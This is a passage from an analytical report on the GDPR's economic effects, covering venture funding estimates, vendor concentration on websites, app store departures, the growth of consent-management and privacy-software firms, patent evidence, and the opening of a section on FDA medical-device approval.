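The triple difference can also understate the harm. Firms in the less exposed industries must also obey the GDPR, so subtracting their losses removes part of the law's effect.

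### A fall compared with what?

European venture funding was flat from 2017 to 2018, according to AdExchanger, while funding for American and other companies rose 50%. On those figures, Europe raised a third less in 2018 than it would have if it had kept pace. Readers often mistake relative estimates like this one for absolute losses. Europe might have fallen behind whatever its privacy law. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11, so Europe was badly placed to share in the growth if very large deals drove it. The number of deals is therefore a fairer test of the GDPR's effect than the amount of money.

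*Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put the fall since the GDPR at more than 50%. It cites the 2018 paper and apparently combines 18% fewer deals with 40% less money per deal, since 0.82 × 0.60 is about 0.49. With the corrected figure of 33% less money per deal, the combined fall would be about 45%, and one of the 2018 paper's direct estimates of the fall in total money is only 26.5%. All of these figures are shortfalls relative to the American trend.

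ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) says that European venture investment has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the law. That figure comes from a 26.1% estimate for the number of deals, which covers the period only up to April 2019. ITIF also gives a cumulative transatlantic funding gap of $1.21 trillion for 2015 to 2024. The GDPR can explain very little of that gap. A loss of $1.6 billion a year in American investment from May 2018 to the end of 2024 would total about $11 billion, less than 1% of the gap, although this excludes any loss from other investors.

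### Did the money go to America instead?

Money that investors move from European to American ventures counts twice in the measured gap, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. This double counting matters less because the American market is much larger. Venture investment averages about 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU, or roughly $140 billion and $35 billion a year at 2018 output. If the whole $1.6 billion had gone to American start-ups, it would have raised their funding by about 1%, while Europe would have lost about 5%. Diversion of American money therefore probably inflates the estimates by a percentage point or so. European investors may have moved money too, but there is no comparable figure for them.

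### Other events in 2018

Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, and spent 2018 negotiating its departure. The 2018 paper counts Britain, Europe's largest venture market, among the affected countries because it adopted similar rules at the same time. American investors who were nervous about Brexit would look the same in the data as those who were nervous about privacy law. The triple difference handles this well if Brexit worried investors in data companies no more than investors in other companies.

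The 2018 paper also includes initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling newly created digital tokens. These boomed in late 2017 and early 2018, then collapsed at about the time the GDPR took effect. If European ventures relied on them more than American ones did, the collapse would look like damage from the law. This may help explain why deal size in the 2018 paper fell more in the group combining health care and finance, where many token companies would appear, than in other technology.

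### After the first year

The effect seems to have faded somewhat. INFORMS describes the falls as larger in the first six months after May 2018 than in the next six, and NBER reports that the American pullback moderated over time. This would be expected if many investors were waiting for the rules to become clearer, but it does not show how much of the fall was permanent. The pandemic makes the following years very hard to interpret. Wagman told AdExchanger that a follow-up study found the pace of EU investment had halved in late 2019 and 2020 while American investment recovered. Martin and von Grafenstein, by contrast, describe EU venture investment as growing until 2021 and declining since, and know of no estimates of the GDPR's effect on innovation after about 2021. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so the later decline is weak evidence of privacy law's effect.

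Fewer deals do not necessarily mean fewer new products either. Martin and von Grafenstein describe research on German firms by the economic institute ZEW, which found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. However, sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. The shift was concentrated among smaller and younger firms and those in knowledge-intensive services. The 2018 paper acknowledges that society might even gain from a lost deal if the start-up would have done harm.

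### Who funded the research, and has anyone checked it?

Wagman acknowledged support from Data Catalyst in the 2018 paper, and he and Jia did so in the June 2025 version. According to Campaign for Accountability's *Big Tech Uses Small Businesses as a PR Shield*, the lobbyist Jake Ward incorporated the Data Catalyst Institute in November 2018, and Google and Facebook support it. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Ward also runs the Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group backed by Facebook, Google, Amazon and the payments company Square. The Data Catalyst Institute has published many papers against competition laws aimed at large platforms. In January 2020 it issued its own report on the GDPR and start-up investment, *Say It Ain't So*.

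Google and Facebook stood to benefit from evidence that data rules hurt small firms. This is a reason to want an independent check, but not evidence of an error. The researchers disclosed the money, and the main study passed peer review.

The evidence most lacks independent checks. Jin and Wagman co-wrote every version, so agreement between versions is not replication. Martin and von Grafenstein, whose work the German research ministry partly funded, reject several well-known GDPR studies as badly flawed. They raise no specific objection to the venture studies but call the falls in funding worrying only "if confirmed".

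### Why a country might prefer lax rules

If investors move their money to avoid strict rules, countries may end up with weaker rules than they would all like. Jia and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating.

Suppose two countries each have venture investment worth 10 points. A strict privacy law reduces a country's investment by 1 point and gives its citizens protection worth 3. If only one country has a strict law, investors also move 4 points from it to the other.

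| This country's score | Other country is lax | Other country is strict |
|---|---|---|
| This country is lax | 10 | 14 |
| This country is strict | 8 | 12 |

Each country scores 2 points more by choosing lax rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose lax rules and score 10, although both would score 12 if they could commit to strict ones. A country that depends on foreign investors has the most to lose by being strict alone, and a country that exports capital may gain when a neighbour is strict.

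The dilemma depends on how much money investors move. If they moved only 1 point instead of 4, a strict country would score 11 against a lax neighbour and 12 against a strict one, while a lax country would score 10 and 11. Each country would then choose strict rules without any agreement. The GDPR also binds foreign firms that sell to Europeans, so investors avoid less of the law by leaving Europe than they would if it bound only local firms.

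## Did the GDPR strengthen the largest technology firms?

The GDPR probably strengthened Google relative to other companies that supply technology to websites, at least for a few months. Google lost customers after May 2018, but its rivals lost more. The GDPR also seems to have raised costs more for smaller firms and discouraged new apps, although Google probably removed many of the apps that disappeared from its store in 2018.

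### Websites and their suppliers

A typical news site uses code from outside companies, known as web technology vendors, that sell its advertising space, count its readers and host its videos. These vendors often receive a reader's internet address or an identifier stored in a cookie, a small file in the reader's browser. The GDPR treats both as personal data, so each vendor adds to the site's legal risk.

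*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured how websites responded to the GDPR. The researchers took the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, leaving 27,303 usable sites. Their software opened each homepage and recorded every vendor the page contacted. The software appeared to be in France, so sites treated it as a European visitor. The researchers scanned the sites once just before enforcement and 13 more times by early December 2018.

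A week after GDPR enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors on average, down from 14.5 to 12.4 per site. Three quarters of the drop came within a few days of the deadline. The table gives changes in the average number of vendors per site and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. A vendor's market share is its share of all links between websites and vendors.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Index before | Index, after 1 week | Index, after 27 weeks |
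|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17% rise in overall concentration is only 25 points, from 146 to 171, on a scale that runs to 10,000. The percentages are also a poor guide to which markets changed most. Concentration rose 88 points in advertising and 239 points in audience measurement, which Google Analytics already dominated. The increase in audience measurement is more than double the 100-point threshold in the U.S. merger guideline.

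The overall index is low partly because Johnson and colleagues count each Google product as a separate vendor. Together, Google's products had 28.8% of all links before the deadline and 31.9% a week later. Counting Google as one firm raises the index by roughly a fifth, from a little under 900 to a little over 1,000. Facebook's share rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6%.

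Google's share rose even though it lost links to websites, because other vendors lost proportionally more. The figures imply that Google's links fell by about 6% and all other vendors' by about 19%. The share of the sites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% to 72%. Concentration rose because websites dropped small vendors that stayed in business. Few vendors closed, and the largest to disappear from mainly European sites had served only 101 of them.

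### Why websites kept Google and Facebook

Johnson and colleagues looked at sites that had used two vendors of the same type and dropped one. When one of the two was Google's advertising platform, the site kept it 98.9% of the time, compared with 93.5% for Google Analytics and 87.2% for Facebook.

Legal risk is one reason websites might favor large vendors under the GDPR. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, point out that a website can be jointly responsible for what its vendors do with readers' data, and that readers can sue the site for a vendor's violation. A site cannot easily check how a small vendor handles data, and a large vendor can better afford a legal fight. Regulators may also pursue Google before the site. Google also offers many services, so data can pass between them without leaving the company, whereas a site that uses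 several small vendors has to share data with each.

Sites may also have kept the large vendors because they were better. Advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers cannot identify readers through cookies, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, and a site that has to cut its legal risk will drop the vendors that earn it least. The data on links cannot separate this motive from legal caution, though concentration rose much more among vendors likely to use personal data (19.3%) than among the others (5.6%). Most sites kept Google and Facebook even though both had stayed out of the industry's standard system for passing on consent choices in 2018, which made them more trouble to keep.

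Readers' consent choices explain little of the rise in vendor concentration. Campbell and colleagues' model predicts that consent requirements favour large firms because people will not bother to consent to small ones. But concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent tool and on sites without one. A survey of 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018 found none that listed its vendors on the first consent screen, so readers rarely had a chance to choose among them. The model could still hold for competition between websites, which this comparison does not cover.

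Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks as much as one with many but has less to gain from them.

### A much smaller estimate

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, including a year before the deadline. They also find that Google gained share in a shrinking market, but its share of all links rose by only about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, compared with 3.1 points in the other study. The concentration index, which here treats Google as one firm, rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7%.

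Much of the difference probably comes from where the data were collected. Peukert and colleagues' crawler was in California, so it recorded how sites treated an American visitor. The GDPR did not apply to about 62% of the sites, which had neither a European owner nor a European audience. These sites still cut their links by 2.2%, perhaps because some companies prefer to run one system worldwide. Sites with both a European owner and a European audience cut theirs by 7.6%. The average cut across the sample was about 4%, which left much less room for market shares to change than the 15% cut in the French scans. The larger estimate is therefore the better guide to what happened to European users, while the smaller one shows how far the effect spread beyond Europe.

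Google's gains were also confined to some markets.

| Market | Google's share before | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Content delivery | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |

Google gained on its rivals in the markets where vendors depend most on personal data and lost to them in two markets it already dominated. Its gain in advertising was small, since its links there fell by 4.0% and the average rival's fell by 4.6%.

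Johnson and colleagues find the deepest cuts in vendors on popular sites, while Peukert and colleagues find them on less popular ones. This apparent disagreement may be partly a matter of units. A popular site that goes from 30 vendors to 26 drops more vendors than a small site that goes from 7 to 5, but it makes a smaller proportional cut (13% against 29%). Peukert and colleagues measure proportional changes, and their popular group contains only 599 sites.

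### Was it the law?

Neither study has a proper control group, because the GDPR also affected sites outside Europe, so both rely mainly on timing. A gradual trend can't easily explain the sudden drop at the deadline, especially since vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year. Peukert and colleagues also checked piracy websites, whose operators are unlikely to care about privacy law, and found no significant change.

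Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of users' data, broke in March 2018 and might have driven sites away from Facebook. Links to Facebook fell after the news, but they fell much more after the GDPR deadline.

The timing of the effect does not rule out decisions by the platforms themselves as a cause. If Google changed its terms for websites in time for the same deadline, the effect of that change would appear on the same day as the law's. Later, in September 2018, Apple's Safari browser began blocking cookies that track people across sites, and Firefox followed in October. Peukert and colleagues found a further fall in vendors' use of cookies after that, even though their crawler used neither browser. The browser changes came too late to affect the measurements taken a week after the deadline, but they may explain some of the difference that remained in December.

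### Did the concentration last?

By December 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their levels before the GDPR deadline. Vendor use was still nearly 3% lower than if it had kept growing at 6% a year. The advertising market did not fully recover. Sites had 6.3% fewer advertising vendors than before the deadline, and the market was 6.3% more concentrated.

By December, sites had restored only a third of the links they cut in the first week, and most of the recovery came from sites taking on existing vendors they had not used before. Consent tools explain less than 2% of the recovery. The lack of fines before the end of 2020 may explain more.

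Two later episodes support this explanation. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its consent system, and in spring 2021 the French regulator set a deadline for websites to comply with its cookie rules. Johnson and colleagues find that vendor use fell and concentration rose both times. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, also reports that the overall change in 2018 faded while the change in advertising persisted. Large vendors may therefore gain during bursts of enforcement, but two episodes are too few to show whether the gains accumulate.

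### Fines on the largest firms

The largest firms also received the largest fines. France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies in December 2020. In January 2022, it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. By comparison, the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* paid €50,000. Ireland fined WhatsApp, owned by Facebook's parent company, €225 million.

These fines offset some of the advantage that large firms gained, but probably not much. A €150 million fine would be the 4% maximum for a company with €3.75 billion in revenue, and Google's revenue is many times larger. Concentration also rose in spring 2021, after Google's first French fine. Websites may feel safer with a vendor that regulators watch closely, because regulators are likely to pursue the vendor first.

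### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, reports that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave Google's Play Store, and that the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. They tracked 4.1 million apps in the store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019.

Users lose more from the new apps that were never launched than from the existing apps that left. A developer knows how many people use an existing app, so the apps that leave are mostly ones that few people want. Nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose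 32% of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay. They also find that the new apps that launched had more users on average, as one would expect if only the more promising ones could cover the higher costs. But they do not report the largest developers' market share.

In a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching a finished app. The survey did not include developers who had already given up.

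*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply from researchers at Oxford, attributes most of the departures to Google, which in 2017 had begun to remove low-quality apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018 and about half a million more by the end of April. The number then held steady until 19 May, before another 750,000 disappeared by October. Nearly half of the loss came weeks before the GDPR took effect, and thousands of developers are unlikely to have quit on the same day by coincidence. Apple's store, which also serves Europeans, had about as many apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first and lost only about 3% in the third. Apple charges developers $99 a year, which clears out abandoned apps continuously. Google charges $25 once, so it had ten years of abandoned apps to remove.

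The reply also attributes the spring losses to a new technical standard that Google announced in December 2017, but the standard applied only from late 2018, so it cannot explain them.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google. Launches fell on both Google's and Apple's app stores, from about 200,000 a quarter on each to about half that by late 2018. Janßen and colleagues argue that this points to the GDPR, since Google does not run Apple's store. But launches began to fall in the second half of 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been filling up. As with websites, there is no large unaffected group to compare against, so the cause remains uncertain.

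Google's removal of apps without privacy policies may have been a response to the coming law. In that case the GDPR contributed to the departures, but Google decided how many apps would go. According to *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, separating the law's effect from Google's is nearly impossible without Google's records.

Apps also disappear quickly in normal times. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that only 33.9% of about 958,000 apps collected in 2017 were still in the Play Store in early 2020. The median app contained code linking it to 9 tracking addresses in 2017 and 11 in 2020, so the law had not reduced tracking in apps, though it briefly did on websites.

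### Costs by firm size

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied a much wider range of firms using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. They compared firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than would be expected from the comparison with US firms.

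The researchers then estimated how much more expensive data must have become to make firms cut back that much. The estimated increase averaged 22%, ranging from 15% in manufacturing to 28% in software. Larger firms had smaller increases, as the fixed-cost argument would predict. However, the method attributes to the GDPR any cut in storage that prices do not explain, so even deleting old files a firm had never needed would count as a cost.

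The GDPR had a small effect on total costs because data are a minor expense for most firms. Storage makes up 23% of what the firms spend on handling information, and computing makes up the rest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised total variable costs by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing, or €18.1 billion a year across the industries they studied. Even if the largest software firms had paid nothing extra, the average software firm would have been at a disadvantage of only about 0.6% of its variable costs.

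These figures leave out fixed costs, such as legal advice. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Compliance therefore took a larger share of revenue from the smaller firms if the large firms had more than about 41 times their revenue. The cloud data also exclude multinationals, so they cannot show what the GDPR cost Google or Facebook.

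## Did the GDPR create an industry selling privacy protection?

Companies selling compliance software, security and advice multiplied after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. This makes the GDPR the closest past parallel to a law that could create a market for AI safety tools. The industry's growth is much easier to show than any gain in privacy.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose figures Johnson cites, counted 368 privacy technology vendors in 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2017. The count may exaggerate the growth, because firms that already sold security or legal software could relabel their products once there was a market for privacy. The association put the average European privacy budget at €1.1 million and the annual base salary of EU privacy professionals at about €99,000. That budget would pay about eleven such salaries, so firms may be spending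 much of the money on their own staff rather than on suppliers.

### Funding for privacy and security start-ups

Wagman's figure of about 50% more investments a month in European privacy and security start-ups comes from his interview with AdExchanger, where he said that similar start-ups in the United States and the rest of the world also gained, but less. The abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* does not mention privacy firms, and neither does the INFORMS press release, which lists the study's other breakdowns, or the summary that Jia and colleagues published in January 2021. The 50% therefore seems to rest on the interview alone, with no margin of error or number of deals given.

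The GDPR can account for only part of the rise, since privacy start-ups were growing elsewhere too. If American deals in the same field rose by 30%, for example, Europe's 50% rise was a relative gain of only about 15% (1.5/1.3). Firms also had other reasons to buy security, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. But American suppliers could sell to European customers, so the GDPR may have caused part of the American rise too, and subtracting all of it would understate the law's effect.

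The extra privacy and security deals could not make up for the general fall in funding. Suppose deals for all other ventures fell by 26%. A 50% rise in privacy and security deals would offset that only if those start-ups had accounted for about a third of all European technology deals before the law. Their share was small, so even a large rise in their deals would hardly change the total.

### What consent tools do

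The best measurements of the industry cover consent management tools, the software behind many cookie banners. A publisher that wants to show personalized advertising adds a few lines of a supplier's code to its website. When a visitor arrives, the code displays a banner, stores the visitor's answer in a cookie and sends it to the advertising companies that want the visitor's data. The supplier also writes the banner's legal wording. It keeps a record of each answer because the GDPR requires firms to be able to prove that people consented.

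Many of these tools follow a standard that the advertising trade body IAB developed. IAB maintains a list of advertising companies, each of which pays €1,200 a year to be listed and declares what it uses data for. Banners often ask for consent on behalf of every company on the list, including those the website has no dealings with.

Hils, Woods and Böhme (2020), in *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web*, tracked six consent management tools with 161 million automated browser visits to pages shared on social media. They estimate that adoption doubled between June 2018 and June 2019, then doubled again by June 2020. The GDPR did not cause all of this growth, because California's privacy law took effect in January 2020 and also brought in customers. Even after this growth, only 925 of the 10,000 most popular websites used one of the six tools. Other sites had built their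 own banners, used a smaller supplier or had no banner.

### Why a handful of suppliers dominate

By May 2020, 150 consent providers had registered with the IAB, but a few held most of the market. Among the 925 sites, OneTrust had 414, Quantcast 233, TrustArc 156 and Cookiebot 99, and the other two suppliers shared 23. For these six alone, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 3,040, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Including the smaller suppliers would lower it somewhat.

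Supplying a consent tool has a high fixed cost and a low cost per customer. The supplier has to track court rulings and regulators' guidance in many countries and update the software to match. Quantcast changed its banner 38 times during the study. A website that built its own tool would pay the whole cost, while a supplier can spread it over hundreds of customers. The IAB's rules also favor outside suppliers, since a site that wants to use the standard without one must register as a provider. None of the very largest sites used any of the six tools, probably because they had the staff to build their own. Adoption was highest among sites ranked between about 1,000th and 5,000th.

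Quantcast took an early lead with a product aimed at the GDPR, but OneTrust overtook it with one that customers could also adapt to California's law. About 38% of sites using Quantcast had an EU or British web address, compared with 16% of those using OneTrust. A supplier that covers several laws can keep growing after demand from the first law levels off. This favors large suppliers over new ones, much as compliance costs favor large regulated firms over small ones.

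### Does demand depend on enforcement?

Martin, Matt and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, distinguish four ways a firm can respond to a data protection law. It can abandon a product, redesign it to comply, knowingly break the law or sell other firms the means to comply. They call the last response "regulation-exploiting innovation", such as tools that anonymize data so that a company can still analyze it. They expect firms to invest in such tools when regulators enforce the law strictly or when customers want compliant products for their own reasons. They conclude from interviews with German start-ups and the lawyers who advise them that the GDPR both stimulated and constrained innovation.

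Hils and colleagues find that websites adopted consent tools when the European and Californian laws took effect. Fines and new guidance had no visible effect on adoption, including France's €50 million fine on Google. This suggests that fear of a new law was enough to sell a cheap product, but it is weaker evidence about expensive ones. British research in Johnson's review found that demand for cybersecurity workers rose by 52% in the sectors that received more attention from the data protection regulator, as one would expect if firms make costly changes only when they think someone will check.

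Earlier American evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. Martin and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that information security rules increased demand for security products, and that research spending at the leading suppliers rose along with demand. The study did not control for other reasons the suppliers' budgets might have grown.

### OneTrust

OneTrust shows how large a supplier can become when a law creates demand for its product. Its founder, Kabir Barday, had been a product director at AirWatch, which made security software for mobile phones. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, he noticed that companies left privacy compliance to lawyers and consultants, who did it by hand. He started building software in 2015 with his savings and money from his father, and launched the company in 2016, two years before GDPR enforcement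 began. His first customers were newly appointed chief privacy officers.

By 2019 OneTrust was signing up more than 1,000 customers a quarter, and it reached $100 million in revenue within three years. It projected revenue of $500 million in 2024. According to its funding announcements, the company was valued at $1.3 billion in July 2019, $2.7 billion in February 2020 and $5.1 billion in December 2020. By July 2023 its valuation had fallen to $4.5 billion, although revenue was still growing. Software company valuations had generally fallen by then, so the drop is not good evidence that demand for privacy tools had weakened.

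Contrary Research cites an estimate that OneTrust holds 29.7% of the market for privacy management software, more than double its nearest competitor's share. It also puts the whole market at $2.7 billion in 2023, and $500 million would be only about 19% of that. The two estimates probably use different definitions of the market. Contrary Research's forecast of $15.2 billion by 2028 is even less certain.

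Among competitors, BigID, also founded in 2016, has raised $306 million, and Securiti, founded in 2019, has raised $156 million. TrustArc began in 1997, certifying websites' privacy practices, so the GDPR enlarged an existing trade as well as leading to new firms.

OneTrust is an Atlanta company, so investment in it counts as American funding, even though the GDPR created much of its business. Its first large funding round came three months after Jia and colleagues' data end. If it had come earlier, it would have widened the measured gap between Europe and the United States and looked like further evidence that the GDPR harmed investment. Counts of European deals miss the suppliers that a European law creates elsewhere.

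### Privacy patents

If the GDPR redirected research towards privacy, the change should appear in patents. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, compares applications to the European Patent Office before the GDPR (2015–17) and after it (2019–22). Its sample contains about 120,000 privacy patents. Tomić and Dragičević treat the GDPR as the cleanest of their three cases because the EU adopted it without a matching programme of subsidies, unlike its climate and AI laws.

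| Growth in privacy patents, 2015–17 to 2019–22 | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| "High-quality" applications | 70.9% | 44.2% | not given |

European privacy patenting grew, but at less than half the American rate. Europe did better than the United States in patents that Tomić and Dragičević classify as high quality. They conclude that the GDPR may have discouraged low-value filings while preserving or stimulating valuable ones.

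The quality filter cannot support that conclusion. It keeps a patent if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. Tomić and Dragičević present this as a stand-in for "triadic" patents, which protect an invention in Europe, the United States and Japan. A firm usually pays for that only when it expects the invention to be valuable. But the filter measures how many countries the people came from, not where they sought protection. It would keep a patent from a team based in Paris, Munich and Milan but drop one from an equally good team based in Boston, Austin and Seattle. The result may therefore show that Europeans worked together across borders more often after 2018, perhaps because of EU research grants that require it.

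Tomić and Dragičević also suggest that low-quality patents filed only at home explain Europe's poor showing in the full data. But all the patents in their data are applications to the European Patent Office, so every American one is already a foreign filing. The growth rates also don't show that low-value filings fell. If high-quality patents made up 20% of the European total before the law, the rest still grew by about 10%. The rest would have shrunk only if the high-quality share had been more than about 32% before the law.

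The patent classes are too broad as well. One covers computer security and the other cryptography, and they include virus detection, copy protection and the encryption behind cryptocurrencies. American companies could have filed many more patents in these classes for reasons unrelated to personal data. The classes probably also miss much of the new industry, because the European Patent Office grants patents on software only if it solves a technical problem, and a tool that records consent may not qualify.

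A second test uses a synthetic control, which compares the EU with a weighted mixture of other economies. The mixture that best matched the EU's privacy patenting before the GDPR was 70% the United States and 30% Japan. After 2018 the EU's share of patenting in privacy technology fell 4.6 percentage points below the mixture's. To check whether this could be chance, Tomić and Dragičević repeated the test on 11 other economies, treating each as though it had adopted the GDPR. The EU's shortfall ranked third out of 12, giving a p-value of 0.25, well short of statistical significance.

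That result is weak evidence in either direction. Even if the EU had ranked first, the p-value would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, so the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. Two of the 11 comparison economies, Britain and Norway, also applied the GDPR. If it reduced privacy patenting there, they don't show what happens without the law. The estimate still points towards harm, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that the GDPR did not suppress innovation.

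Tomić and Dragičević compared 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and found that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of GDP. They found much larger roles for fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. But they measured regulation with the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers barriers to competition such as licensing rules and state ownership, not data protection. A country could adopt the strictest privacy law without changing its score, so the 2% figure is almost no evidence of how the GDPR affected research spending.

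The paper's own checks raise further doubts about its patent comparison. In one, European and American privacy patenting appear not to have been on parallel trends before the GDPR. In another, the law's apparent effect almost disappears after controlling for the cumulative number of EU policy documents on privacy. The paper interprets this as firms responding to years of political signals before the law applied. That is plausible, but a running total can only rise, so it can easily track anything else that rises over the same years. A simpler comparison in the paper may be more informative. European companies' research spending on digital services stayed at 15% to 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible change in 2018.

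### Did the industry protect anyone?

A website can buy a consent tool without giving its visitors any more privacy. Hils and colleagues found that most of the 414 sites using OneTrust showed a banner that let visitors accept everything with one click but sent them to another page for other choices. Only 2.4% had a cookie banner with an opt-out button, and 40% of those buttons led to further steps. Among Quantcast's customers, 55% offered a one-click refusal. On one site that used TrustArc, accepting closed the banner immediately, while refusing took at least seven clicks and 34 seconds of waiting as the software contacted other companies.

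Other audits found similar problems. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, studied 680 popular British sites that used the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% met minimal requirements that the researchers drew from European law. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, found at least one suspected violation on 54% of the 560 sites they tested in detail. Some banners recorded consent even after the visitor had refused.

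These results are easier to understand given that the customer is the website, which chooses the tool and earns more when visitors agree to tracking. Suppose a site earns €10 per thousand visits from people who consent and €5 from people who refuse. With no refusal button on the first page, 90% consent and the site earns €9.50 per thousand visits. With one, 67% consent and it earns €8.35. A site with 100 million European visits a year would lose €115,000 a year by adding the button. If the fine for leaving it out were €1 million, omitting it would still be more profitable unless the annual chance of a fine exceeded about 11.5%. With no fines until the end of 2020, a supplier that made refusal easy by default would have been selling a product that cost its customers money.

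Firms wanted evidence that would satisfy a regulator, which explains much of what they bought. A banner with a stored record of consent provides some evidence, even if the consent would not stand up to scrutiny. Johnson reports that regulators complained repeatedly about websites loading advertisers' code before visitors had responded to the banner. Audits and tougher guidance can move the market closer to real protection, because the same software can display a fair banner if the law requires one.

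The gap between compliance and protection is also likely to be widest in the consent industry. Other products may have done more good. Firms need an inventory of their data before they can delete what they do not need, and the fall in data storage that Demirer and colleagues measured in European firms left less for a thief to steal, though nobody has shown how much of that fall came from purchased software. Many firms also became better at answering individuals. When researchers asked 15 firms for copies of their personal data, almost all replied quickly, although the replies left out some of the information the GDPR requires. But annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020, which Johnson also reviews, found no increase in how much control the students felt they had over their data.

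Security tools are harder to judge. Because firms must now report breaches, the number of known breaches can rise even while security improves. American hospitals suffered more publicly reported breaches after they adopted encryption, which suggests that buying protective technology does not guarantee protection, perhaps because staff become less careful or thieves find another way in. Newer privacy technologies do not guarantee it either. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's data from them. Less noise makes the statistics more useful but weakens the protection, and Johnson notes that many organisations using the method add so little noise that they give up most of the privacy.

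## Do approval rules for medical devices keep small firms out?

Approval rules for medical devices probably keep some small firms out. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved some types of device into a class with lighter rules, more firms entered, and inexperienced firms increased their activity most in percentage terms. But established firms entered too, and the FDA moved only devices that had been on the market for years. There is much less direct evidence on venture funding.

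### What the FDA requires

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. The costs and shares in the table come from Rogers (2025), *Regulating the Innovators*.

| Class | Examples | What a firm must usually do | Average cost | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors | Register its facility | Not given | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | Hearing aids, daily-wear soft contact lenses | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | $24 million | 56% |
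| III (high risk) | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | Prove safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | $75 million | 2% |

The Class II route is called 510(k) clearance, and the Class III route is called premarket approval. A third route, De Novo review, is for novel devices of low to moderate risk (*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, 2026). Trials for Class III devices can take years. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trial took a median of three years for 27 devices that the FDA had given priority because they met an unmet medical need.

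The cost figures come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which reported their own spending and may have had an interest in making the rules look expensive. If the figures are roughly right, a device that earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales needs $300 million in lifetime sales to repay the Class III cost and $96 million to repay the Class II cost. A large firm can cover these costs from its profits, while a start-up has to raise the money from investors before it has sold anything.

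### When the FDA moved devices to a lighter class

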